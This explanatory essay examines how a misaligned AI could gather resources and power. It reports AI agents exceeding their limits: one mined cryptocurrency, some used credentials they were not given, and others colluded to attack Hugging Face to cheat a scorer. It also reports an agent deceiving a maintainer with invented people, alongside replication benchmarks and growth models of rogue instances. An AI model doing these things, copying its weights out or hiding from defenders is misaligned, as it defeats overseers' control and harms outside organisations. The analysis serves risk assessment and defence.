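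Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, around 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies have to attract workers and please customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs security forces who will follow orders. If AI does the work, people lose the influence this gives them, although they may still have the right to vote or own shares.

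Competition pushes organisations to hand more work and decisions to AI. Suppose a distributor of hospital supplies requires a person to approve every large order, which takes a day. A rival lets its AI agent buy immediately and gets the best prices. The distributor can drop the approval or lose customers. Governments face similar pressure from other countries, above all in defence, where a slow decision could lose a battle. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers must pay payroll taxes and meet safety standards for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI systems. Expectations also speed up the shift. If people think AI will soon do a job, fewer of them will train for it, which gives employers more reason to use AI.

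People might not notice how much they had lost, because the economy could be growing quickly, public services could be getting more efficient and crime could be falling. Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative disempowerment* when people stay prosperous but have less and less say. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

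Some obvious remedies would move the problem elsewhere. For example, if AI took most jobs, a government could tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for their living, but the government would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that rely mainly on oil income, whose governments can take less notice of their citizens.

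For a misaligned AI, delegation has a great advantage over theft, because the AI can control resources without breaking any rule. A purchasing agent, for example, might be authorized to spend $10 million. It starts to accumulate resources only when it gets people to give it more than the task needs, such as by exaggerating the risk of shortages to get a bigger budget. Even then, a manager would find this hard to tell from honest advice.

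Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only competition among many systems, not that any AI behave like this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reaches the same outcome starting from a single agent. It argues that the agent could rationally wear down people's ability to overrule it, even if its final goal was not misaligned, because human vetoes get in the way of whatever it is trying to do.

The change could also begin before agents work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If these teams were more productive but the people in them mostly accepted the AI's proposals, a growing amount of important work would reflect the AI's tendencies, even though a person had approved all of it.

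### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that theories of gradual disempowerment treat technology as the main driver of events and people as passive. In these theories, each loss of influence leads to the next, and little counteracts it. Jedlička finds it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make depositors withdraw their money and bring down even a solvent bank. Similarly, workers who expect AI to replace them could organise against it long before it does. Jedlička expects such conflict to slow, redirect or reverse the spread of AI in some places.

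*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that disempowerment would be permanent only if people lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. For example, a company that lets an agent buy its stock can still replace the agent.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated resistance. They argue that organisations that resist will lose to those that don't, and that companies profiting from AI will use their money to influence laws and public opinion. They cite the tobacco industry, which did this for decades. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, so the example also supports Jedlička. Opposition came late, and it worked because voters, courts and doctors still had influence.

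Which view is right therefore depends largely on timing. Strikes and refusals to obey orders are effective while employers still need workers and armies still need soldiers. If opposition grows before AI replaces them, Jedlička is probably right that the path will be much less smooth than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Their argument is strongest for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as automating security forces. It is weaker for automating a firm's purchasing department, which is easy to reverse as long as someone remembers how to do the job.

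### Comparing the sources

The speeds in this table are rough judgements, since no AI has yet gained large resources by any of these routes.

| | Outside economy | Developer's machines | Willing delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Days to rent a few servers; probably months or years to build a large income | Possibly hours to start; weeks or months to extend, if Cotra's later steps are possible | Years, with sudden jumps when an organisation adopts a new system |
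| **Visibility** | Payments and rentals leave records, but many companies each hold a small part | The company has detailed logs, which the AI may be able to alter; outsiders see very little | Mostly open, but each step looks like ordinary business |
| **Who could intervene** | Cloud companies, exchanges, online marketplaces, the police | The company's own staff; regulators if they find out | Managers, shareholders, voters, lawmakers and military commanders |

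A misaligned AI could combine these sources. An agent on its developer's machines might copy its weights to rented servers so that it could survive a shutdown at the company. The copies would then need money and would face the same obstacles as any other agent trying to support itself. The first step would be easier to hide if the company delegated server orders to agents. An unexplained order may go unnoticed among the thousands that agents place each day, whereas it would stand out if people ordered every server.

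## What have AI systems acquired so far?

Researchers have tested whether AI agents can rent servers, copy themselves and earn money, usually by instructing them to try. The agents have managed most of the individual steps towards supporting themselves, though under easier conditions than they would meet outside the tests. Agents have also taken resources that nobody told them to take, both during training and while working on other tasks. These have mostly been worth little, with one large exception in July 2026.

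### Copying onto new machines

An AI can outlast a shutdown only if a copy of it runs somewhere else. In April 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released *RepliBench*, a set of tests for this ability. It divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or compute, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running for a long time. It tests these with 20 families of tasks, such as signing up for a cloud account or moving the weights off a protected server. The AI agents tested worked in a closed environment, with imitation payment and cloud companies where possible.

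AISI tested seven leading models. The best one passed 15 of the 20 task families, or 9 when AISI counted only the hardest versions of the tasks. To pass, a model needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts meets that standard. Outside a test, a model that failed to steal a set of weights might not get another attempt, because the failure could alert the owner.

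The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency payments, and they persuaded some simulated people to give them money. But every model failed a simulated bank identity check, and they struggled to set up copies that kept running. AISI expected scores on the identity check to rise soon, as image generators improved. Some other scores may have been too low because certain models reported finishing tasks they had not started, skipped steps that looked unethical, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

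According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still best at obtaining money and compute, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running.

A real attempt would have to get through every stage without anyone noticing. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI also warns that its tasks are simpler than their real-world equivalents, and it thought 2025 models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

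Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, has since tested several stages in a single run. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the group instructed agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a model on it without human help. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Released | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
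|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus models rose from 6% to 81% between two releases nine months apart. Each figure comes from only 36 runs, so the true rates are uncertain, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their main figures. This makes sense for measuring ability, but it greatly affects the result for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that refused more than half the time.

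Most of the recent gain came from greater skill at installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine after the break-in, a step where models had been weak on RepliBench. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the server in all 37 of the runs it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only 6 (16%). Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 and produced a working copy in 29 (81%).

The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than copies of themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. A closed model trying to escape would first have to steal its weights from the company that owns it.

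Open-weight models don't face that obstacle, and several Qwen models copied themselves. The small Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, copied itself in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. In some runs, agents skipped the copying and downloaded the weights from the public site Hugging Face, without anyone suggesting it.

Air and colleagues also showed that a copy could make further copies. In a single demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one set of instructions. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy breaking into the next server. In repeated tests with a larger Qwen model, 19% of first-generation attempts produced a working copy, compared with 9% of second-generation and 6% of third-generation attempts.

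The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple weakness and none of the defences that a company would normally add, and an intruder who got in could easily find the login details for the whole machine. The researchers also told the agents which server to attack. On the open internet, an agent would have to find a vulnerable server with a powerful enough chip and room for the weights, which take up about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model. Few publicly accessible servers have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think that finding one is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Suitable servers should become easier to find as capable models get smaller and more companies install such chips.

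The agents were also following instructions, so the results show what they can do when asked. There is less evidence about what they do unasked. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. As far as the model could tell, it then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training, so the high rate depended on a very specific threat.

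An agent may also start extra copies of itself as part of its job. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of keeping an online service available on a cluster of computers. Each agent was part of the service, and an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it to save resources. To complete the task, the agent had to notice this and set up a separate installation that the process did not affect.

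Of the 21 model set-ups, 14 never completed the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, succeeding in 70% of runs. Many agents kept adding copies to the original installation while the process kept removing them. Some started far more copies than they needed. Claude Sonnet 4 started more than three copies in 90% of its runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 80%, although it completed the task in only 20%.

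The instructions told the agents to take "appropriate measures" to keep the service going, so some copying was part of the job. The surplus copies are more relevant to accumulation because they used compute the task did not require. But they could result from clumsiness, since an agent that keeps repeating a command that doesn't work will also make many copies. The models date from 2024 to mid-2025, so newer ones may do better at the task and waste less. In an earlier experiment on the same kind of cluster, the laboratory found that some capable models respected limits on copying while others of similar ability did not. Whether a model respects such limits therefore seems to depend on its training as well as its capability.

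### Earning money

A copy of an AI on a rented server runs only as long as someone pays the rent, and freelance work is one way an AI could try to earn that money. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the work. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

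An agent has a harder time when it must find its own way to make money than when a freelance client describes what they want. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made $0 in four runs. Even if an agent cost only $1 an hour to run, it would have needed to earn $96 in that time to support itself, or about 2% of its starting money.

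Four days is a short time to start a business, and many people would also have earned nothing. Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run real businesses, gave an agent more to work with by putting it in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The agent ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

These results contrast with the same generation of models' success at breaking into servers. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to how easily an agent can measure its progress. An agent that attacks a server or writes a program quickly finds out whether an attempt has worked and can try again, but a shop manager may wait weeks to learn that a decision was wrong and can't get the money back. If this is right, agents will probably earn their first reliable income from work that someone can check quickly,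 such as fixing software bugs. Scores on hacking and coding tests would also be a poor guide to how well an agent could support itself.

### Small amounts taken during training and research

In *Let It Flow* (2025), a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba describes ROME, an AI agent it built. During training, ROME used some of the chips it was running on to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a cryptocurrency network in return for a chance to earn new coins. Nobody had asked it to, and mining did not help it complete its tasks.

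The team learned of this from the firewall that guards Alibaba's cloud servers, not from its training records. The firewall reported a burst of security violations from the machines where ROME was training. The staff first suspected an outside intruder or a faulty setting, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. In the most serious case, the agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, which could have let someone bypass the server's normal defences.

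ROME's clearest gain was computing time. Mining cryptocurrency would have given it money only if it could also spend from the wallet that received the coins. It is unclear why ROME mined, since mining should not have raised its score in training. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of letting the agent use tools during training, but this does little to explain it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team then tightened the restrictions on ROME and changed its training to discourage such behaviour.

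Other agents have taken resources for reasons that are easier to guess. In a test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem with the help of an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account for using GPT-3.5 had no credit left. The agent noted that the scorer would check only its answers. It then searched online, found someone offering a different model for free and used that.

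A similar breach occurred in *RSIGym* (Meng, Du et al., 2026), a study of how well AI agents can improve other AI models. Each agent had $500 per run to spend on services such as training and testing. The agent's own reasoning did not count towards this budget and used separate login details, which were stored on the agent's machine. Shortly after one run began, Claude Opus 5 found these details and used them to send requests to about 14 models. It checked its balance before and after each request, and the balance did not change.

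Opus 5 completed 15 requests, worth about $0.06. A second AI monitoring the run live reported them to the researchers, who stopped the run and excluded it from their results. Lack of money is an unlikely motive, because the run had only just begun. The agents in this part of the study never spent more than 84% of their combined budgets, and one spent less than 7%. Access to other models is a more plausible motive, since the rules allowed the agent to learn from only one outside model. A spending limit would not have prevented this, because the requests never reached the account it applied to.

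### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened on a different scale. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine it: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack grew out of a test of hacking skill for which OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

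About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked.

The agents gained access to Hugging Face, the use of outside machines, and one another's labour, which may have been the most valuable to them. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed on the internet, and shared them with the others. The next day, agents began running code on the company's servers.

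One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all the assignments that agents gave each other while it was active. The recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this agent. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group, and several ended their own runs this way.

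Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group achieved results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. But the agents also duplicated each other's work, and some disputes over shared tools escalated into conflict.

The agents did not get what they were looking for. They had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked another company to get past this check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not built.

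They did not become independent of OpenAI either. They ran on compute that OpenAI supplied, and their number grew when OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11. By the morning of July 12, many runs had ended, including those of every main attack coordinator the investigators identified. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, partly because the attack had found so little of use. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many runs ended, so it is unclear whether any defender helped end them.

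These findings have some limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their account, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they admit it was often unreliable. They also missed a small share of the messages. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore approximate, and the investigation did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

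In May 2026, two months before the attack, METR reported that agents inside the four companies it studied could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust. The agents made obvious mistakes when they tried to avoid notice, and a deployment that did anything substantial would have given the company many chances to find it. An outside tester at Anthropic estimated that a badly misaligned model would be caught within days or weeks, and that it could secretly use about as much compute as it takes to run one copy of a leading model. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

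Outside organisations other than Hugging Face were also affected. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages about their tasks. This gave them a place to communicate on someone else's machine. Separately, an agent that AISI was testing tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to win the approval of a real maintainer, and it sent messages and files directly to other real people. AISI had never seen an agent target real people in this way. If the attempt had worked, the agent would have gained human helpers who did not know they were helping an AI.

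Other reported break-ins are harder to interpret. Furze's *Rogue AI* mentions that a group of open-source agents took 2,500 personnel records from a government in the Asia-Pacific region. If a person directed the agents to take them, the case is an example of misuse and is weak evidence of what agents take on their own.

### Did the agents go "rogue"?

News reports often call the agents in these incidents "rogue". Techdirt objects that the word treats software as a person and hides more important questions. The agents in the July attack were taking an OpenAI test of advanced hacking, for which the company had relaxed some safeguards. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that some critics therefore found the outcome unsurprising. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, added that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI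 raise money because investors take such stories as a sign that the models are powerful.

The word can also shift blame from the company to its product. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give such agents hacking tools and let them run for days without monitoring. On this view, the incident was a failure of supervision, and companies should supervise their agents better or build a different kind of AI.

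The critics are right that the July attack did not require an agent with secret long-term plans. But an agent can overstep its assigned task while working on it, like a builder who breaks into a neighbour's garage to borrow a ladder. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, because they expected it to be useful and were inclined to help the other agents. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. This finding comes from outside investigators whom OpenAI did not pay, so OpenAI's interest in publicity doesn't explain it.

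The July attack faded as the agents' runs ended, which is consistent with the critics' view that systems take resources only for an assigned task. ROME is a counterexample, because its mining served no task that anyone had given it.

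## How fast could a holding grow?

An AI that earns more than it spends could use the profit to start more instances, which would earn profits too. Its holding would then compound as long as the work stayed profitable and defenders did not remove instances too quickly. The growth rate depends heavily on a few prices and on how long each instance keeps running.

### Break-even and replication

Qu and colleagues set two conditions for this kind of growth. The first is break-even. An agent can fund itself if, over some period such as a week,

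expected income ≥ model use + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

Failed attempts raise the average cost of each finished job. If an attempt costs $2 and the agent succeeds one time in four, each finished job costs it $8 on average, so it would lose money on jobs that pay $5. Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive test measures an agent's income and costs together, so a high score on a test of paid work does not show that an agent could support itself.

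An agent does not have to break even every day. It could be profitable only occasionally, or in only one narrow kind of work, and shut down between profitable periods with its money in a wallet.

The second condition is replication. If λ (the Greek letter lambda) stands for a rate, a population of instances persists when

λ(new instances) > λ(takedown)

Only copies that work count as new instances. Money links this condition to the first one, because an agent that exactly breaks even has no money left to replace the instances it loses. Its population will die out if defenders keep removing instances, even at a low rate.

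### A simple growth model

Suppose every instance earns the same amount and spends its whole profit on new instances, while defenders remove a fixed share of the population each day. The two conditions then combine into one formula:

daily growth = (daily income − daily running cost) ÷ cost of adding an instance − daily takedown rate

Suppose an instance costs $3.50 an hour to run, which is close to the price of renting one chip. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents used 32 chips for 104 hours at a total cost of about $12,000, or $3.60 per chip-hour, including the agents' own running costs. Suppose also that the instance earns $5 an hour and that a new instance costs $2,500, enough to cover about a month of running costs in advance.

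Each instance then makes $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, which is 1.44% of the price of a new one. Without takedowns, the population grows by 1.44% a day and doubles in 48 days (0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the daily growth rate). Each row after the first in this table changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Daily growth | Doubling time | Time from 1 instance to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
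| None | 1.44% | 48 days | 1.3 years |
| Defenders remove 1% of instances a day | 0.44% | 157 days | 4.3 years |
| Defenders remove 2% of instances a day | −0.56% | Never; halves in 124 days | Never |
| Income is $10 an hour | 6.24% | 11 days | Under 4 months |
| Adding an instance costs $25,000 | 0.144% | About 480 days | 13 years |

These figures illustrate how the parts fit together and are not a forecast. Nobody has observed an agent with these finances, and $5 an hour is high compared with what agents have earned on their own. The blogging agent made about $1.20 an hour. At that rate, an instance with these costs would lose $55 a day.

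The results vary so much because profit is the small difference between income and costs. Doubling the income more than quadruples the profit, and a 30% fall in income eliminates it. The formula assumes that new instances start earning at once. If each took ten days to start, the 11-day doubling time would rise to 17 days, and the 48-day doubling time to about 55.

An instance in the first row needs 69 days to earn the price of a replacement. If defenders remove 1% of instances a day, the average instance lasts 100 days and pays for 1.44 replacements. If they remove 2% a day, it lasts 50 days and pays for only 0.72. This population therefore shrinks if the average instance lasts less than 69 days, even if defenders take longer to find some of them.

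### Which defences change which numbers

Defenders can change every number in the formula at the accumulation stage. A job site that closes an agent's account cuts the agent's income. A cloud company that turns the agent away may force it to use a more expensive seller, which raises its running cost. Customer identification makes each new instance harder, and so more expensive, to set up. The takedown rate depends on how quickly defenders shut instances down.

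To stop growth in the first row of the table, defenders would have to cut the agent's income by 30%, raise its running cost by 43%, or remove 1.44% of its instances a day. Making new instances more expensive would never stop growth by itself, because an agent with any profit can eventually save up for one. But it would make takedowns far more effective. At $25,000 per new instance, removing 0.15% of instances a day would be enough to shrink the population.

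Defence at creation mostly determines how many instances there are at the start, if any. If better security cut the starting number from ten to five, the population would reach any given size one doubling time later, which is 48 days in the first row. Cutting the number to zero would prevent the growth. Alignment training can also reduce income if it makes an agent unwilling to make money from crime.

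### What would slow growth down

No population could keep doubling for long. Well-paid work would probably run short first. Suppose customers spend $12,000 a day on one kind of work and the AI's instances do all of it. With 100 instances, each earns $120 a day, or $5 an hour. With 143, each earns only $84 a day, which just covers its running cost, so growth stops.

A limited market also makes takedowns less effective. If defenders removed 2% of these instances a day, the population would settle at about 90, because each removal would leave more work for the rest. Under the fixed-income formula, the same removal rate would shrink the population to nothing. The limited market is one reason Qu and colleagues could be right that central control would affect how common such agents are without eliminating them.

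The AI would also face competition from lawful agents. Li and Bye (2026) work for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, they estimate that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper one. Running day and night, the more capable agents would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Li and Bye think demand may not grow fast enough to employ them all.

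Companies will start more agents wherever agents earn well above their running cost, and this competition will tend to eliminate the profit that a misaligned AI needs to grow. Criminal profits are partly protected because lawful companies don't compete for them.

**The stock of chips** also limits growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates, from company reports and other indirect evidence, that the AI chips sold have more total computing power than 15 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its individual estimates have an uncertainty range of about a factor of two, and some of the chips may not be running yet. Even so, a population starting with one instance on one chip and doubling every 11 days would need more than 15 million chips within nine months.

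Rents would rise long before that. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found in May that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If rent rose by a dollar an hour, taking the running cost from $3.50 to $4.50, the doubling time would triple from 48 days to 144.

The stock of chips is also growing, and the table can be compared with that growth. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

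A population that doubles every 157 days grows about fivefold a year. That is only slightly faster than the growth in the world's capacity to run agents, so the population's share of all AI work would hardly change. A population that doubles every 480 days grows 1.7-fold a year, so its share would fall even as its numbers rose.

**Attention** tends to increase with size, because more instances mean more payments, more accounts and more customers who might complain. Suppose the daily takedown rate starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points for every 100 instances. The population in the first row of the table would then stop growing at 1,440 instances, because defenders would be removing 1.44% of them a day.

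Defenders might also remove many instances at once. If an investigation uncovered a method that all the copies used to hide, and defenders shut down 90% of them, the population would need 160 days to recover at 1.44% growth a day. If defenders also took down a steady 1% a day, it would need 523 days. With two such sweeps a year, the population could recover between them only without the daily takedowns. To avoid the sweeps, agents would need skills they have so far lacked. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found agents significantly weaker at tasks that require stealth or an understanding of what an adversary will do.

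A large population might respond by splitting into small groups that use different methods and don't know about each other. This would limit the damage from any one discovery, but each group would have to find its own work and suppliers, so adding instances would cost more.

**The developer's newer models** would gradually make a stolen copy obsolete. Unless the copy can improve itself, it stays roughly as capable as it was when it was stolen, while the developer keeps training better models. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Customers will pay less for the copy's work once a better model is on sale.

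If each instance's income starts at $5 an hour and falls by 5% a month, it will no longer cover the instance's running cost after seven months. By then the population will have grown about fourfold, compared with 21-fold if income had stayed at $5 an hour. After that, the population will have to shrink unless savings cover the shortfall.

The owner can also outspend it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for about 1.3 million of the instances in the example, at $84 a day each. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year, almost as fast as the population that doubles every 157 days.

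An AI on rented servers could keep up by switching to newer open-weight models, which Epoch AI estimates are only six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. But the new model would have been trained differently and might not share the old one's goals, so the AI could lose control of its holding by upgrading.

### What could speed growth up

**Cheaper inference** (running a finished model) would lower the running cost. If that cost fell from $3.50 to $1.75 an hour and income stayed at $5, the doubling time would drop from 48 days to 22. At $1 an hour, which MiniMax reported for one of its models, it would be 18 days. Such falls are plausible, since Li's two growth figures imply that a given amount of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also reports that the price of a given level of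 AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

But income probably wouldn't stay at $5. Lawful agents would also become cheaper to run, and competition would lower the price of AI work by much of the saving. Cheaper inference therefore helps a misaligned AI most if its income doesn't depend on that price, for example because it comes from gifts or fraud. Cheaper inference also lowers the income an agent needs to break even, so one that earns very little could keep running, even if its population grew slowly.

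**Self-improvement** could raise income, lower costs or make instances harder to find. Zhou and colleagues recently studied one part of this, the training of new models. They gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight chips each and asked them to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model that did not yet follow instructions well. The agents had to use public data and got no human advice on how to do the research.

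After 104 hours, the model's average score on tests that the agents did not know about had risen from 9.2 to 48.2. The version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions scored 47.9. The agents raised the score by combining known training methods and building on each other's partly trained models.

This is still some way from an AI that improves itself. The agents trained a model far smaller than themselves, and it matched a version that had already been released in July 2025. Zhou and colleagues had also built a system that ran the experiments for the agents. All four agents settled on the same source of training data within the first hour, and they rarely checked whether the answers in it were correct. An AI trying to improve a model as capable as itself would need far more compute and would have no finished version to show that its target was achievable.

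The cost of research does give large populations an advantage. Suppose a project costs $12,000, like this one, and raises every instance's income by 10%, or $12 a day. A single instance would take 1,000 days to recover the cost, but 100 instances would take 10 days. The higher income would cut the doubling time from 48 days to 36. Some improvements might therefore be worthwhile only once a population was fairly large, just as competition and attention were starting to slow its growth.

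**Stealing compute** instead of renting it would remove most of the running cost. If that cost fell to zero and the other assumptions held, each instance would make $120 a day and the population would double every 14 days. An AI that paid for nothing would not need to break even, so its growth would depend only on how quickly it could install new copies on machines it broke into and how long those copies lasted.

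That second condition may be harder to meet on stolen machines, because their owners would want to remove an intruder. In the 14-day example, defenders could make the population shrink by removing 5% of the instances a day, which would give each an average life of 20 days. Attempts to copy can also fail. In Palisade Research's tests, third-generation copies succeeded in only 6% of their attempts to make another copy. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor, and on a real network each failure could alert someone.

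A sudden gain could matter more than any change to the daily growth rate. A million dollars, roughly what Truth Terminal's coins were worth at one point, would pay for 400 instances at $2,500 each. A single instance that grew by reinvesting its profits at 1.44% a day would need almost 14 months to become 400. An AI that diverted 1,000 of its developer's chips, as in the earlier example, would gain even more at once.

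## How much would be enough for a catastrophe, and could one happen without accumulation?

How much is enough depends on what the AI is trying to do, how capable it is and who opposes it. For example, a thousand instances would be plenty if it only needed to outlast a shutdown, but far too few if it had to fight an army.

### Why there is no single threshold

The most demanding aim, complete world domination, requires what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a large enough lead in technology and other assets to achieve it. The lead is relative to whoever else exists at the time. According to the reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may be much harder than destruction because a ruler may also have to withstand every later attack.

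An AI could do enormous harm without getting that far. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) defines a *major strategic advantage* as enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths. An AI might also aim lower and try only to act more freely and protect itself from more powerful AIs. It could survive with a few profitable instances if nobody was looking hard for them. It may need only one damaging secret to blackmail someone.

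How much a misaligned AI would need to cause a catastrophe depends on the strength of its opposition as well as its own ability. Sotala notes that the better the world's defences are, the more skilled at biological warfare an AI must be to pose a major risk. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of rivalry between the United States and China, applies the same reasoning to countries. It finds that no fixed level of AI guarantees supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap between the two sides. A misaligned AI's resources would likewise be less useful to it if its opponents had AI systems nearly as good.

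A small group would have to become far more powerful to dominate the world. In the online discussion of Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one participant argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget would not have to outproduce the rest of the world, because an AI could concentrate on matching the main armies or steal what others produced. The researcher Paul Christiano replied that the project would still be smaller than the world's armed forces if it became 1,000 times more productive, and would have only a modest share of world output at 10,000 times. He thought governments were more likely to seize a rich newcomer's assets than to let it rob everyone else.

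Others in the discussion cited Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions after arriving with a few hundred men. But local enemies of the empires joined both men in large numbers, and diseases the Spanish brought killed many of their opponents. The comparison suggests that a small force can win if it gathers allies, which is a form of accumulation.

### Winning by numbers

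Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs would not need to be cleverer than people to defeat them, because they could outnumber them. He starts from the fact that training a model takes far more compute than running it, measuring both in *FLOP* (single arithmetic operations).

Karnofsky assumed that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP a second to run. The compute used for training could then run the model for

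10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run 300 million instances for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. If the instances earned money and rented more chips, there could soon be billions.

In Karnofsky's main scenario, people start most of these instances because they find them useful. To defeat humanity, the instances would have to work together and have at least one "headquarters" that nobody could shut down. The headquarters could be property rented by human allies, or a company's own servers if the AIs could disguise what they were doing there.

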